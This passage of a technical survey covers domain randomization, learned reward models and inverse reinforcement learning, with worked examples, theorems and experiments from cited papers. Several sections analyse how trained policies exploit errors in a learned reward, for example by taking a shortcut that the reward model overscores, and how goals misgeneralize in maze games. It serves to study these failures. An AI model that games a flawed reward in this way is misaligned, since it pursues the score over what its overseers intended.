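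The guarantee fails completely if a mistake is irreversible. Suppose an episode starts in front of $M$ one-way doors, only one of which leads to a reward, and the right door differs between environments. The policy can't tell in advance which door is right, so it can only guess. It guesses wrong with probability $1 - 1/M$, and then it loses almost all of $H$.

The guarantee can also fail when the real environment is very unusual. In another example from Chen and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 0.5 per step in every environment. A second action gives less than 0.25 in every environment except one, where it gives 1. With 405 environments and 100-step episodes, trying the second action once loses more than 0.25 in each of 404 environments, or more than 101 in total, and gains at most 50 in the remaining one. The randomized policy therefore never tries it. If the unusual environment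 is the real one, the policy gets a total reward of 50 out of a possible 100, even though that environment was in the training set.

For this reason, *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) calls average-case training unacceptable for many safety-critical applications. Training on the hardest environments instead can make a policy too cautious. In the paper's example, an adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets, and the robot receives a penalty if it searches and fails to get the bowl. The adversary can choose a locked cabinet, so the robot learns not to rely on searching, even though the bowl is always within reach in deployment.

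### Fitting the randomization to real data

Engineers often have recordings of the real system that they can use to choose which environments to simulate. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that draws the simulator's settings from a bell curve whose centre and width are chosen to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible. They prove that the curve narrows to the true settings as the number of recordings grows, if the recordings include situations that distinguish the true settings from all others.

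Once the fitted distribution gives the real environment a probability of at least one half, instead of $1/M$, the earlier worst-case bound of $MB$ falls to $2B$. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the probability reaches one half after some finite number of recordings, but their result does not give that number.

If the recordings are not informative enough, fitting only narrows the settings to a set that match the recordings equally well. For example, the force needed to push a box slowly across a level table depends on the product of its mass and its friction coefficient. A heavy, slippery box and a light, rough one can therefore produce the same recordings of slow pushes, but a policy that later has to lift the box must use a different force for each.

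The real world may also differ from every simulated environment. For this case, Fickinger and colleagues add $4H^2\Delta$ to the bound, where $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the real and fitted transition probabilities over all states and actions. For an episode of 100 steps, this term is smaller than the largest possible loss only if $\Delta$ is below 0.0025.

Stronger results exist for linear quadratic control, a standard problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost grows with their squares. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that, with a well-chosen sampling distribution, domain randomization's excess cost eventually shrinks at the best possible rate as data increase. Designing for the single best estimate of the system achieves the same rate.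 When data are scarce, robust control does better than either method because it can stabilize a system known only roughly.

*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) examines the assumption that training finds the best average policy. For the same kind of system, it gives an algorithm that lowers the average cost at every iteration and keeps the system stable. If the cost also meets a condition on its shape, the algorithm reaches the optimum. The paper leaves guarantees for nonlinear systems, which include most robots, to future work.

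Real data can also help engineers decide when to stop widening the range. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) train several networks to predict the policy's return, and keep widening the range until the networks' predictions on a small real dataset agree closely enough.

All of these methods take the reward or cost as given. Recordings of a drawer's motion can show how stiff it is, but not whether someone wanted that drawer open. The agreement test has the same limitation, because all the networks learn from the same reward. If a reward model overrates the wrong drawer, the networks can all predict a high return for opening it.

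### Putting a learned reward into the theorem

None of these papers considers errors in a learned reward. The argument below is an unpublished deduction from Chen and colleagues' theorem.

Suppose that training uses a learned reward $\hat r$, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem does not require the reward to be correct, so it applies to $\hat r$ exactly as it did to the true reward $r$. Chen and colleagues note that their result extends easily to rewards that differ between environments. This matters here because a reward model may give different scores to the same behaviour when the lighting or layout changes. If $G$ stands for the bound from the theorem, then

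$$\max_\pi J_{\hat r}(\pi, e^*) - J_{\hat r}(\pi_{\text{DR}}, e^*) \;\le\; G$$

This limits how much *learned* reward the policy loses in the real environment. To get to the true reward, split the regret into three parts, as in the bound for a single environment. The middle part, which was never positive there, can now be as large as $G$:

$$J_r(\pi^*, e^*) - J_r(\pi_{\text{DR}}, e^*) \;\le\; G + H\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}[r - \hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_{\text{DR}}}}[\hat r - r]\Big)$$

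The two averages are now taken along each policy's paths in the real environment. One is how much the learned reward under-scores the best policy $\pi^*$, and the other is how much it over-scores the policy trained with randomization.

The theorem limits $G$ but not the reward errors. The reward errors also become a larger part of the bound as episodes get longer. Making an episode four times as long roughly doubles $G$, but it quadruples the reward term if the average error per step stays the same. With good environment coverage and long episodes, nearly all of the bound comes from errors in the reward model.

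The theorem can even guarantee that an exploit transfers. Take the earlier reward model that was right 999 times in 1,000. It correctly gave 0.99 per step to ordinary situations, but gave 1 to a worthless region where a policy could spend at most half its time. Suppose that the real environment contains such a region. A policy that spends a share $f$ of its time there collects at most $0.99 + 0.01f$ of learned reward per step, and the best possible is 0.995. Being within $G$ of the best over $H$ steps therefore requires

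$$f \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} - \frac{100\,G}{H}$$

As episodes get longer, $G/H$ approaches zero, and the randomized policy has to spend nearly half its time in the worthless region. This holds even if the reward model is perfect in the other $M - 1$ environments, because the theorem guarantees a nearly optimal learned score in whichever environment is the real one.

### Which errors does averaging remove?

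This seems to contradict the idea that randomization discourages a policy from relying on errors that appear in only some environments, but both can be true. Which one applies depends on whether the policy can tell the environments apart.

Split the reward model's error in environment $e$ into its average over all training environments and the remainder:

$$\hat r_e(s,a) - r_e(s,a) = b(s,a) + u_e(s,a), \qquad \frac{1}{M}\sum_e u_e(s,a) = 0$$

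The average $b$ is the shared part of the error, and $u_e$ is the environment-specific part. If a policy follows the same path in every environment, the environment-specific parts cancel in its average return and only $b$ affects training. For example, independent errors of typical size 0.4 in 100 layouts leave an average error of about 0.04. But if half the variance in these errors comes from a common cause, the average error is about 0.28, and adding more layouts barely reduces it.

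If the policy behaves differently in different environments, the environment-specific parts need not cancel. A small example shows how much this matters. A robot can take the intended route, which is truly worth 1 and which the reward model scores at 1, or a shortcut that is worthless. In a share $q$ of the layouts, the reward model scores the shortcut at 1.5, perhaps because a reflection makes the task look finished. In the other layouts it scores the shortcut at 0.2. (Dividing all the scores by 1.5 would bring them into the theorem's range without changing any choice.)

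A policy that cannot tell the layouts apart has to make the same choice in all of them. On average, the shortcut scores

$$1.5q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 1.3q$$

which is more than 1 exactly when $q$ exceeds $8/13$, or about 62%. Above that share the policy takes the shortcut everywhere, and below it nowhere. A policy that can recognize the layouts takes the shortcut wherever it scores 1.5, which is exactly the share $q$.

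Recognition is often imperfect in practice. Suppose the policy sees a cue, such as a bright patch on the floor, that correctly identifies the type of layout 80% of the time. The policy takes the shortcut whenever the probability of an overrated layout, given the cue, is above $8/13$. Because the shortcut is worth nothing and the intended route is worth 1, each percentage below also equals the average true reward lost per 100 attempts.

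| Layouts where the shortcut scores 1.5 | Shortcut taken without recognition | Shortcut taken with an 80% reliable cue | Shortcut taken with perfect recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 0% | 38% | 30% |
| 60% | 0% | 56% | 60% |
| 70% | 100% | 62% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When 30% of the layouts contain the error, the unreliable cue does more harm than perfect recognition. The policy takes the shortcut in most of the layouts where the shortcut scores 1.5, but also in some where the shortcut scores only 0.2, because the cue is wrong there.

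Averaging therefore removes only environment-specific errors that the policy cannot recognize, and only if the correct scores outweigh them. An error that appears in every layout remains, regardless of what the policy can see. When an error appears in many layouts but not all, recognizing it helps somewhat, because the policy can then avoid the shortcut in layouts where the reward model scored it correctly.

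The size of the error matters as well as how often it appears. If the reward model gave the shortcut 5 instead of 1.5, the threshold would fall from $8/13$ to $1/6$, so an error in 17% of the layouts would make the policy take the shortcut in all of them. Clipping the scores at 1.1 would raise the threshold to $8/9$, which makes averaging more effective for a policy that cannot recognize the layouts. A policy that can recognize them would still take the shortcut wherever the error appears, because 1.1 is more than 1.

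### Memory helps with physics and undoes the protection

Training rewards a policy for learning to recognize which layouts contain the error. When 60% of them do, a policy that can't tell the difference earns an average learned score of 1, and one that always can earns $0.6 \times 1.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.3$. A policy could therefore give up to 0.3 of learned score in each episode to find out which kind of layout the robot is in, and still score no worse than one that never finds out.

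Memory makes this possible by letting a policy infer the physics. Chen and colleagues point out that without it, a policy's loss per step stays large in the worst case. But if the floor's friction is different in layouts where the reward model errs, the robot can use the same test to work out both how to move and when to take the shortcut. Making the environments more distinct improves the guarantee but also makes the errors easier to recognize.

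Without memory, the policy would lose the guarantee and might still not regain the protection, because a robot with a camera can often recognize a layout from a single image. If a reflection causes an error in the reward model and also appears in the policy's input image, the policy can learn to use that reflection as a cue.

Randomized training is more likely to protect the policy if the policy cannot observe the cause of the reward error. Suppose the reward model uses a camera that the policy does not have, and engineers randomize the camera's position independently of everything else. Errors that depend on the position would then average out, because nothing the policy observes would reveal when they occur, but errors that appear from every position would remain.

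Fitting the randomization to real data can remove the protection in another way, because as the fitted distribution narrows, there are fewer different environments to average over. If the overrated layouts differ from the others in a setting that the data determine, $q$ moves towards 0 or 1. The error disappears from training as $q$ approaches 0 and becomes a shared error as $q$ approaches 1. Fickinger and colleagues propose a bonus for broader distributions to stop the range from collapsing, but they intend it to make physical skills transfer more reliably.

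### When training goes beyond the reward data

So far the reward model's errors have stayed the same while the policy's training changed. But training under wider conditions can put the policy in environments where the reward model is much less accurate.

Suppose that a simulator contains 100 kitchen layouts and that the reward data come from only 10 of them. The reward model scores whole attempts between 0 and 1. Its error is 0.01 in the 10 covered layouts and 0.4 in the other 90. A policy trained only in the covered layouts learns from scores with an average error of 0.01. If it trains on all 100 equally often, the average error becomes

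$$0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.361$$

Environment coverage has improved tenfold, but the scores used in training are 36 times less accurate.

Bad scores in the other layouts can affect the policy even in the 10 covered layouts. If the policy cannot tell the layouts apart, it chooses one behaviour for all of them, and 90% of the evidence for that choice comes from poorly scored layouts. Telling them apart helps because the policy can then follow the accurate scores where they exist, without the bad scores influencing its behaviour there.

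A good reply in favour of wide training is that a policy trained only in the 10 covered layouts may still meet the other 90 once it is deployed. The reward model's errors in those 90 layouts cannot have misled it, but it will not have learned to handle their stiff drawers and awkward corners.

Which policy is worse depends on whether training on inaccurate scores is better than no training in those layouts. Suppose no score is wrong by more than 0.4. Two behaviours are then ranked correctly if their true values differ by more than 0.8. A success worth 1 scores at least 0.6 and a fumble worth 0 scores at most 0.4, so training still moves the policy from fumbling to success. But a near miss worth 0.5 could score 0.9 while the success scores 0.6, so training would favour the near miss.

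If the wide policy settles on that near miss, it earns 0.5 in the uncovered layouts. The narrow policy might do better there if its skills carry over and it succeeds in 70% of attempts, or worse if it succeeds in only 20% and fumbles the rest. If the two policies perform equally well in the covered layouts, how often the robot meets an uncovered one changes the size of the difference between them, but not which policy is better.

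The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of failure is. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, wrong-drawer openings rose slightly more than successes. If we count a fumbled attempt as zero, the training was worthwhile only if opening a wrong drawer does less harm than a success does good. That is probably true for a kitchen drawer but probably not for a medicine cabinet.

Engineers could compromise by training in the uncovered layouts less often. If these made up 10% of the training episodes instead of 90%, the average error would fall from 0.361 to 0.049. This would give the accurate scores much more weight if the policy cannot recognize the layouts. It would help much less if the policy can, because the policy with the highest average score then chooses the highest-scoring behaviour separately in each layout, however rare. With enough training, it would still learn to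 exploit the errors in all 90 uncovered layouts.

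## Proofs and small simulations: learning the reward from several environments

Collecting reward data in more environments can correct the reward model, whereas training the policy in more environments leaves the model unchanged. Most of the theory concerns inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer infers the reward from an expert's demonstrations. The observer usually can't determine the whole reward from a single environment, no matter how long it watches.

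### Two rewards behind the same behaviour

Suppose that pressing a button leads to outcome A or outcome B, each with probability 1/2. Pressing is worth 1 on average if both outcomes are worth 1, and also if A is worth 10 and B is worth −8. An expert who cares about the average behaves identically in both cases, so demonstrations cannot reveal whether the rewards are (1, 1) or (10, −8).

In a second environment, the same button leads to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1. Pressing is still worth 1 if the rewards are (1, 1), but it is worth 8.2 if they are (10, −8). If the observer knows that the average is 1 here too, the rewards $x$ and $y$ of the two outcomes must satisfy

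$$0.5x + 0.5y = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9x + 0.1y = 1$$

and only $x = y = 1$ does.

If an expert's choices are slightly random, they can reveal these averages. The usual model is an *entropy-regularized* expert, who maximizes reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. In a single choice, such an expert picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{v/\lambda}$, where $v$ is the option's average reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the expert can either press or take a safe option worth 2. The expert presses 27% of the time if pressing is worth 1, and 99.8% of the time if it is worth 8.2. A few demonstrations in the second environment would therefore rule out (10, −8).

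Varying only the policy's environments can make errors in the learned reward more harmful. Suppose (1, 1) is correct, but the engineers saw demonstrations only at probability 1/2 and settled on (10, −8). They then train a policy in environments where the probability $p$ of outcome A varies evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. The learned value of pressing is $1 + 18(p - 0.5)$, which exceeds the value of the safe option when $p$ is above about 0.56. A policy that can recognize $p$ will press in about 43% of the environments and lose 1 each time. A policy trained only at $p = 0.5$ would have chosen the safe option everywhere and lost nothing.

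### How general the problem is

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the button example generalises. Their theorem covers any model of expert behaviour, including all the standard ones, in which the rewards of the possible next states matter only through their average. If the transition probabilities change, even slightly and in a single state, some reward that fits the observed behaviour perfectly has different optimal policies from the true reward in the new environment. A stronger version shows that two rewards that both fit perfectly can be as far apart in the new environment as any two rewards can be, on a scale that tracks worst-case regret.

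They illustrate this with a robot on a slippery grid. When the robot tries to step right, it lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 3 for landing directly to the right and 0 for either diagonal, while another gives −3 for landing directly to the right and 3 for either diagonal. Both average 1 per attempt. If the floor stops being slippery, the robot always lands directly to the right, so the first function gives 3 per attempt and the second gives −3.

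Rewards can also move between time steps without changing the expert's behaviour. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, the reward

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

leads to the same optimal policy as $r$, where $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. This is *potential shaping*. The robot receives $\Phi$ when it enters a state and pays it back when it leaves.

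The button example is a case of this. Ignore discounting, and let $\Phi$ be −9 in A, 9 in B and 0 elsewhere. Shaping changes the rewards collected in the two outcomes from (1, 1) to (10, −8), and adds $-9p + 9(1-p)$ to the reward for pressing. That correction is zero at $p = 0.5$, so (10, −8) fits there without adjustment. At $p = 0.9$ the correction should be −7.2, and leaving it out raises the value of pressing from 1 to 8.2. In general, the correction depends on the transition probabilities, so a shaped reward that is harmless in one environment can be harmful in another.

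### Building environments that force a choice

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this problem from a harmless ambiguity. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change what the expert would do in any environment. The harmful ambiguity arises when the expert never faced a choice in the observed environment that would distinguish between the possible rewards. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to square $x$. This could mean that only $x$ has a reward, or that square $y$, which lies on the way, has a smaller one. The agent's behavior after the walls are moved shows that $y$ has a reward too. A further maze shows that the agent prefers $y$ when it is at most 4 steps away and $x$ is at least 11 steps away.

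An observer who can build any environment needs only a few to learn the agent's reward. Amin and Singh first run a knockout tournament to find the most rewarding state. They pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. One environment tests every pair at once and halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the least rewarding state. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Each new environment adjusts the odds of these gambles and halves the remaining uncertainty about each state's reward. For 100 states and an accuracy of 1% of the reward range, the whole procedure takes about 21 environments.

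Amin and Singh consider a set of environments varied enough if any two non-constant rewards lead to different behaviour in at least one of them, unless the rewards differ only by a constant and a scale factor. Real laboratories cannot create any environment they like, so the paper also considers a fixed list and proposes choosing at each step the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of reward functions. This rule eliminates nearly as much as the best possible strategy while needing only a logarithmic factor more environments.

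Amin and Singh also tested how accurately the reward can be inferred from a single environment. They used mazes of 10 by 10 squares, in which one random square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried 100 mazes with a range of settings for the inference method. Even in the best single-maze result, the inferred reward for at least one square was off by more than 5.

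### When two ordinary environments are enough

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that an observer can often recover a reward function, up to a constant, from only two environments, without designing either. The result assumes entropy-regularized experts who share one reward function, and an observer who knows each expert's policy exactly. A single expert's policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping, which leaves one free number per state. Two environments are enough if the only rewards that fit both experts' policies differ from the true one by a constant.

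Rolland and colleagues turn this into a test on the transition probabilities. Write $T^i_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and $I$ for the identity matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

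The matrix has one column for each of the $2|S|$ free numbers. Its rank is the number of them that the two experts' behaviour determines, and the only one it leaves undetermined is the constant.

Many environments pass this test. Environments with 18 states, 5 actions and random transition probabilities passed for all 100 random seeds that Rolland and colleagues tried. Two grids with 100 squares also passed, although they differed only in how often the agent slipped to a random neighbouring square. Even two experts in the same environment can be enough if they discount future rewards at different rates.

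Some parts of a reward remain hidden no matter how many environments the observer uses. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes regardless of what anyone does. If the reward includes a bonus for rainy days, no expert's behaviour would reveal it. The bonus does no harm as long as the robot cannot affect the weather.

Engineers therefore don't need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward learned in two environments is guaranteed to give an optimal policy in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. They tested this on a grid where random wind pushes the agent. Once they had observed four experts, each under a different wind distribution, further experts added no information. The recovered reward still differed from the true one, but it led to the optimal policy under a new wind distribution.

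### When the observer has only a sample of demonstrations

The rank test gives only a pass or a fail, which makes it unreliable when the observer has to estimate the experts' behaviour. Suppose that in the second environment the button leads to A with probability 0.51 instead of 0.9. The two equations still have only one solution, so the environments pass the test. But (10, −8) now gives an average of 1.18, and an observer who knows the average only to within 0.1 may be unable to distinguish 1.18 from 1.

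Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where the recovered reward is the exact reverse of the true one. The expert wants to be in one of two states. In the first environment, actions have no effect on where the expert goes. In the second, one action in one state has a tiny effect. The two environments pass the rank test together, but the experts show almost no preference between actions, so a reward for being in the wrong state explains their behaviour almost as well as the true reward. In a third environment, the agent can choose to stay in the right state or leave it, and a policy trained on the reversed reward does badly because it tends to leave.

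They therefore measure how different two environments are by an angle. Each environment's shaped rewards form a flat surface in the space of all rewards, like a plane in three dimensions. Any two such surfaces share the line of constant rewards, just as two pages of an open book share the spine. The *second principal angle* $\theta_2$ measures how far the surfaces open away from that line. If both experts' behaviour is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the recovered reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

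$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the entropy bonus, the rewards and the environments. "Sufficiently different" now has a degree. With the other quantities fixed, reducing the angle from 60° to 1° multiplies the bound by about 3,300, so the recovered reward has to explain the demonstrations 3,300 times more accurately for the same guarantee.

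The two researchers checked this on a windy grid, with one expert facing a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds widened the angle, brought the recovered reward closer to the true one, and improved its performance under a south wind and in a windless grid with rearranged controls. The bound is usually too loose to predict a loss. With the standard entropy bonus, it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the effective length of an episode.

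Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from one expert works in environments close enough to the original. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which applies to even the smallest change, because the two papers treat the size of the rewards differently. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size and measure the distance between them after rescaling, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit their size and accept small losses. At a probability of 0.51, the rewards (10, −8) give a value for pressing the button that is off by 0.18. The rewards (1000, −998) fit the demonstrations at 0.5 equally well, but at 0.51 they give a value of 20.98. Engineers who clip their learned rewards are closer to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's case, although collecting more demonstrations in the original environment does not reduce the remaining error.

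### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

A laboratory can usually set up only a fixed list of environments and collect a limited number of demonstrations. Changing a robot's load or the friction of its floor is easy, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) works out which environments to use.

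They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. For each environment $P$, a matrix $H_P$ records how strongly the optimal behaviour responds to a small change in the weights. If the behaviour does not respond to a change in some direction, demonstrations from that environment carry no information about that direction. The remaining directions form the environment's *identifiable subspace*. Combining these subspaces for all the environments on the list gives the identifiable part of the reward, which is all that demonstrations in those environments can determine. In the button example, demonstrations at probability 0.5 can determine the sum of the two rewards but not their difference.

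The learning procedure starts with a warm-up that cycles through the list, because the first estimates of the reward are too poor to guide the choice. It then picks the environment with the largest information gain:

$$g(P) = \max_{v}\; \frac{v^\top H_P\, v}{v^\top H\, v}$$

Here $H$ is the total information collected so far, and $v$ ranges over the identifiable directions. The gain is large when an environment would be informative about some direction that earlier demonstrations barely covered. After each new demonstration, the procedure re-estimates the reward and recalculates the gains.

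Suppose the button's true rewards are (1, 1) and the observer has nine demonstrations at probability 0.5 and one at 0.9. The gain from another demonstration is 0.11 at 0.5 and 1 at 0.9. In a new environment where A has probability 0.1, the gain is 1.44, so the procedure chooses that environment next. If the list contained fifty more environments at 0.5, the procedure would skip them too, whereas an observer who took each environment in turn would use most of the allowed demonstrations on them.

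Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the loss in an environment is at most its information gain multiplied by a factor that is the same for every environment, so the guarantee is weakest where there is most left to learn. With $n$ demonstrations, active selection reduces the worst loss on the list to the order of $d_\star d_U/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent identifiable directions, and $d_\star$ measures how noisy the demonstrations are compared with the information they carry. If the environments are instead used in turn, the same analysis gives a bound with the number of environments in place of $d_U$. With 100 environments and $d_U = 10$, that bound is ten times as large.

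### The part of the loss that more demonstrations cannot remove

The robot may have to work in an environment that was not on the list. For this case, Villin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{n} \;+\; g_\perp(P)\,B^2$$

again apart from logarithms. The constant $B$ limits the size of the reward weights. The quantity $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly the optimal behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no environment on the list can identify.

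The term $d_\star d_U/n$ shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but $g_\perp(P)B^2$ is a bias that does not depend on $n$. Better selection from the same list of environments cannot reduce this bias, so reducing it requires adding a suitable environment to the list.

If every demonstration of the button came from a probability of 0.5, the demonstrations could not identify the difference between the two rewards. The bias would be small at a probability of 0.51, because the difference hardly affects the average there. At 0.9 it would be 1,600 times as large. The list therefore needs environments that expose whatever will matter in deployment, and twenty environments that all expose the same thing are no more useful for this than one.

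This condition requires the demonstrations to determine the weights, which then give the reward everywhere. Unlike the coverage coefficient, it does not require the expert to have visited every situation that a later policy might reach. The policy's own training environments do not appear in the condition, so domain randomization could leave the bias in place while producing a policy that scores well on the biased reward.

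Some researchers try to do without new environments. Villin and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Hao and colleagues that proves guarantees for transfer from one source environment to one known target, provided the source data cover the situations that arise in the target. Villin and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Lazzati and Metelli, which accepts that several rewards are consistent with the data and chooses one that remains acceptable across them.

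### Random environments and mazes

Villin and colleagues tested their method on small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each training list contained 10 sets of transition probabilities, or *dynamics*, and the observer received 100 demonstrations in total. In "uniformly diverse" lists, every pair of dynamics was about equally different, as measured by principal angles. "Arbitrarily diverse" lists had some dynamics close together and others isolated. After the observer learned the reward, the researchers measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics.

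| Method | Loss × 100, uniformly diverse list | Loss × 100, arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Reward learned by taking environments in turn (round-robin) | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned by active selection after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward learned by active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Expert's actions copied in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
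| One robust policy imitated across environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

These are averages over 20 runs, with standard errors below 0.4. On the uniform lists, nearly all the benefit came from using several environments. Taking turns among the environments cut the loss by 83% compared with one fixed environment, and active selection from the start cut it by only another 9%. This makes sense because the environments were about equally informative, and active selection visited them almost equally often.

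On the arbitrary lists, the choice of environment mattered much more. Round-robin selection cut the loss by only 20%, and active selection cut the remaining loss by another 36%. Active selection concentrated on dynamics that were informative about many others, and on the most isolated one. Both methods had the same ten environments available, so much of the round-robin loss must have come from collecting demonstrations in the wrong environments, not from gaps in the list.

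Even so, active selection reduced the loss by 48% on the arbitrary lists and 84% on the uniform ones, compared with a fixed environment. The reduction was probably smaller on the arbitrary lists because several of the ten dynamics can be close to each other, which leaves fewer distinct ones and may make some directions of the reward depend on a single isolated environment. Some of the remaining loss may be bias, and some may come from directions that 100 demonstrations could not determine accurately. The experiment does not show how much comes from each.

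With only one environment, copying the expert's actions gave a lower loss than learning a reward and training on it. This is expected from the theory, since a reward that fits one environment can favor the wrong actions in another. The robust policy in the last row, which learns directly from experts in several environments, came fairly close to the reward methods on the uniform lists. Its task was also harder, because the same policy had to work in all 1,000 unseen environments, whereas the reward methods trained a new policy for each one.

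The simulations also tested an earlier method for choosing environments (Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024), which looks for dynamics where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. Its losses were 3.32 on the uniform lists and 16.52 on the arbitrary ones, so it beat taking turns only on the arbitrary lists, where the environments differed unevenly. It also needs far more computation, because it must solve many planning problems before each choice.

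A second experiment used lists of 100 mazes, each with 49 squares, randomly placed walls and three goals with unknown rewards. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking turns reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60, which suggests that the warm-up in the proof is longer than necessary.

Active selection often chose mazes in which the walls blocked every goal. In these mazes the expert wandered at random, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than any other. An environment can therefore be useful for collecting reward data even if its task is impossible, although it would teach a policy little about how to reach a goal.

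### What the results assume about people and environments

All these proofs assume a close link between the expert's behaviour and the true reward. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert is optimal, apart from a known amount of randomness. If that is only roughly true, their guarantees still hold, with an extra error proportional to the expert's shortfall. Skalse and Abate's result is stricter. If an observer assumes an entropy-regularized expert and wants the learned reward to rank all policies correctly, the observer can safely be wrong only about the weight of the entropy bonus.

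Adding more environments does not correct a mistake that the expert makes in all of them. Suppose people rarely open the bottom drawer because it is awkward to reach, even when they need something in it. An observer who ignores the awkwardness would conclude that they do not want the drawer open, and demonstrations from more kitchens would seem to confirm this. The reward model would then have the same error in every kitchen, and randomized training cannot remove it.

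In the earlier example of the coffee cup and the laptop, changing the table's friction would not show whether people were protecting laptops or electronics in general. The demonstrations would have to include a phone or a camera, and the features would have to distinguish electronics from other objects. The proofs vary only how the world responds to actions and keep the states and actions the same, so they do not cover new objects or unfamiliar camera images, which cause many of the errors in visual reward models.

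The experiments also use environments small enough to list every state, with known transition probabilities. Each reward update requires finding a new optimal policy for every environment used so far, which would take a lot of computation in a realistic robot simulator. Villin and colleagues suggest using the last hidden layer of a neural network as the features, but leave this to future work.

The results apply to demonstrations, while many reward models learn from comparisons. With demonstrations, the ambiguity arises because the expert chooses actions before knowing the outcome. Asking someone whether they prefer outcome A or outcome B would separate (1, 1) from (10, −8) without a second environment, but the reward model would still have to extrapolate to outcomes that nobody has compared.

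## Maze experiments: how much variety domain randomization needs

Maze games are convenient for studying goal misgeneralization because researchers can move the prize, watch where the policy goes and calculate the best possible score. These experiments show how much variety, and what kind, a policy needs when the reward is correct. When the reward is learned, the outcome also depends on how accurately the reward model scores the unusual levels that supply the variety.

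### A coin that is always on the right

The earlier coin example comes from a game called CoinRun. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of the game, with different layouts but the coin always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent collected it in 59% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, and the trained agent did not seek the coin out, so it probably hit most coins by accident on its way to the end.

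The agent learned to handle obstacles from the 100,000 layouts, but the coin was at the end of the level in all of them. A little variation in the coin's position helped a lot. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, and the agent ran past it much less often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* spread the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

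Other tasks needed more variety. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* varied the cheese's position within a region around the upper right corner. The mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large. In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The random placement could teach the agent to ignore position, but gave it no way to learn whether colour or shape mattered.

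### Levels that separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turns these observations into a theory. In its main example, the true goal is to reach the cheese, which usually lies in the top left corner of a maze, and the stand-in goal is to reach that corner. When the cheese is in the corner, the same path achieves both goals, so training doesn't favor either one. A level with the cheese elsewhere is a *distinguishing level* because training on it can favor one goal over the other.

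More exactly, a level $e$ is distinguishing by a margin $C$ if some policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the stand-in goal loses more than $C$ of true return there:

$$\max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi', e) - J_r(\pi, e) > C$$

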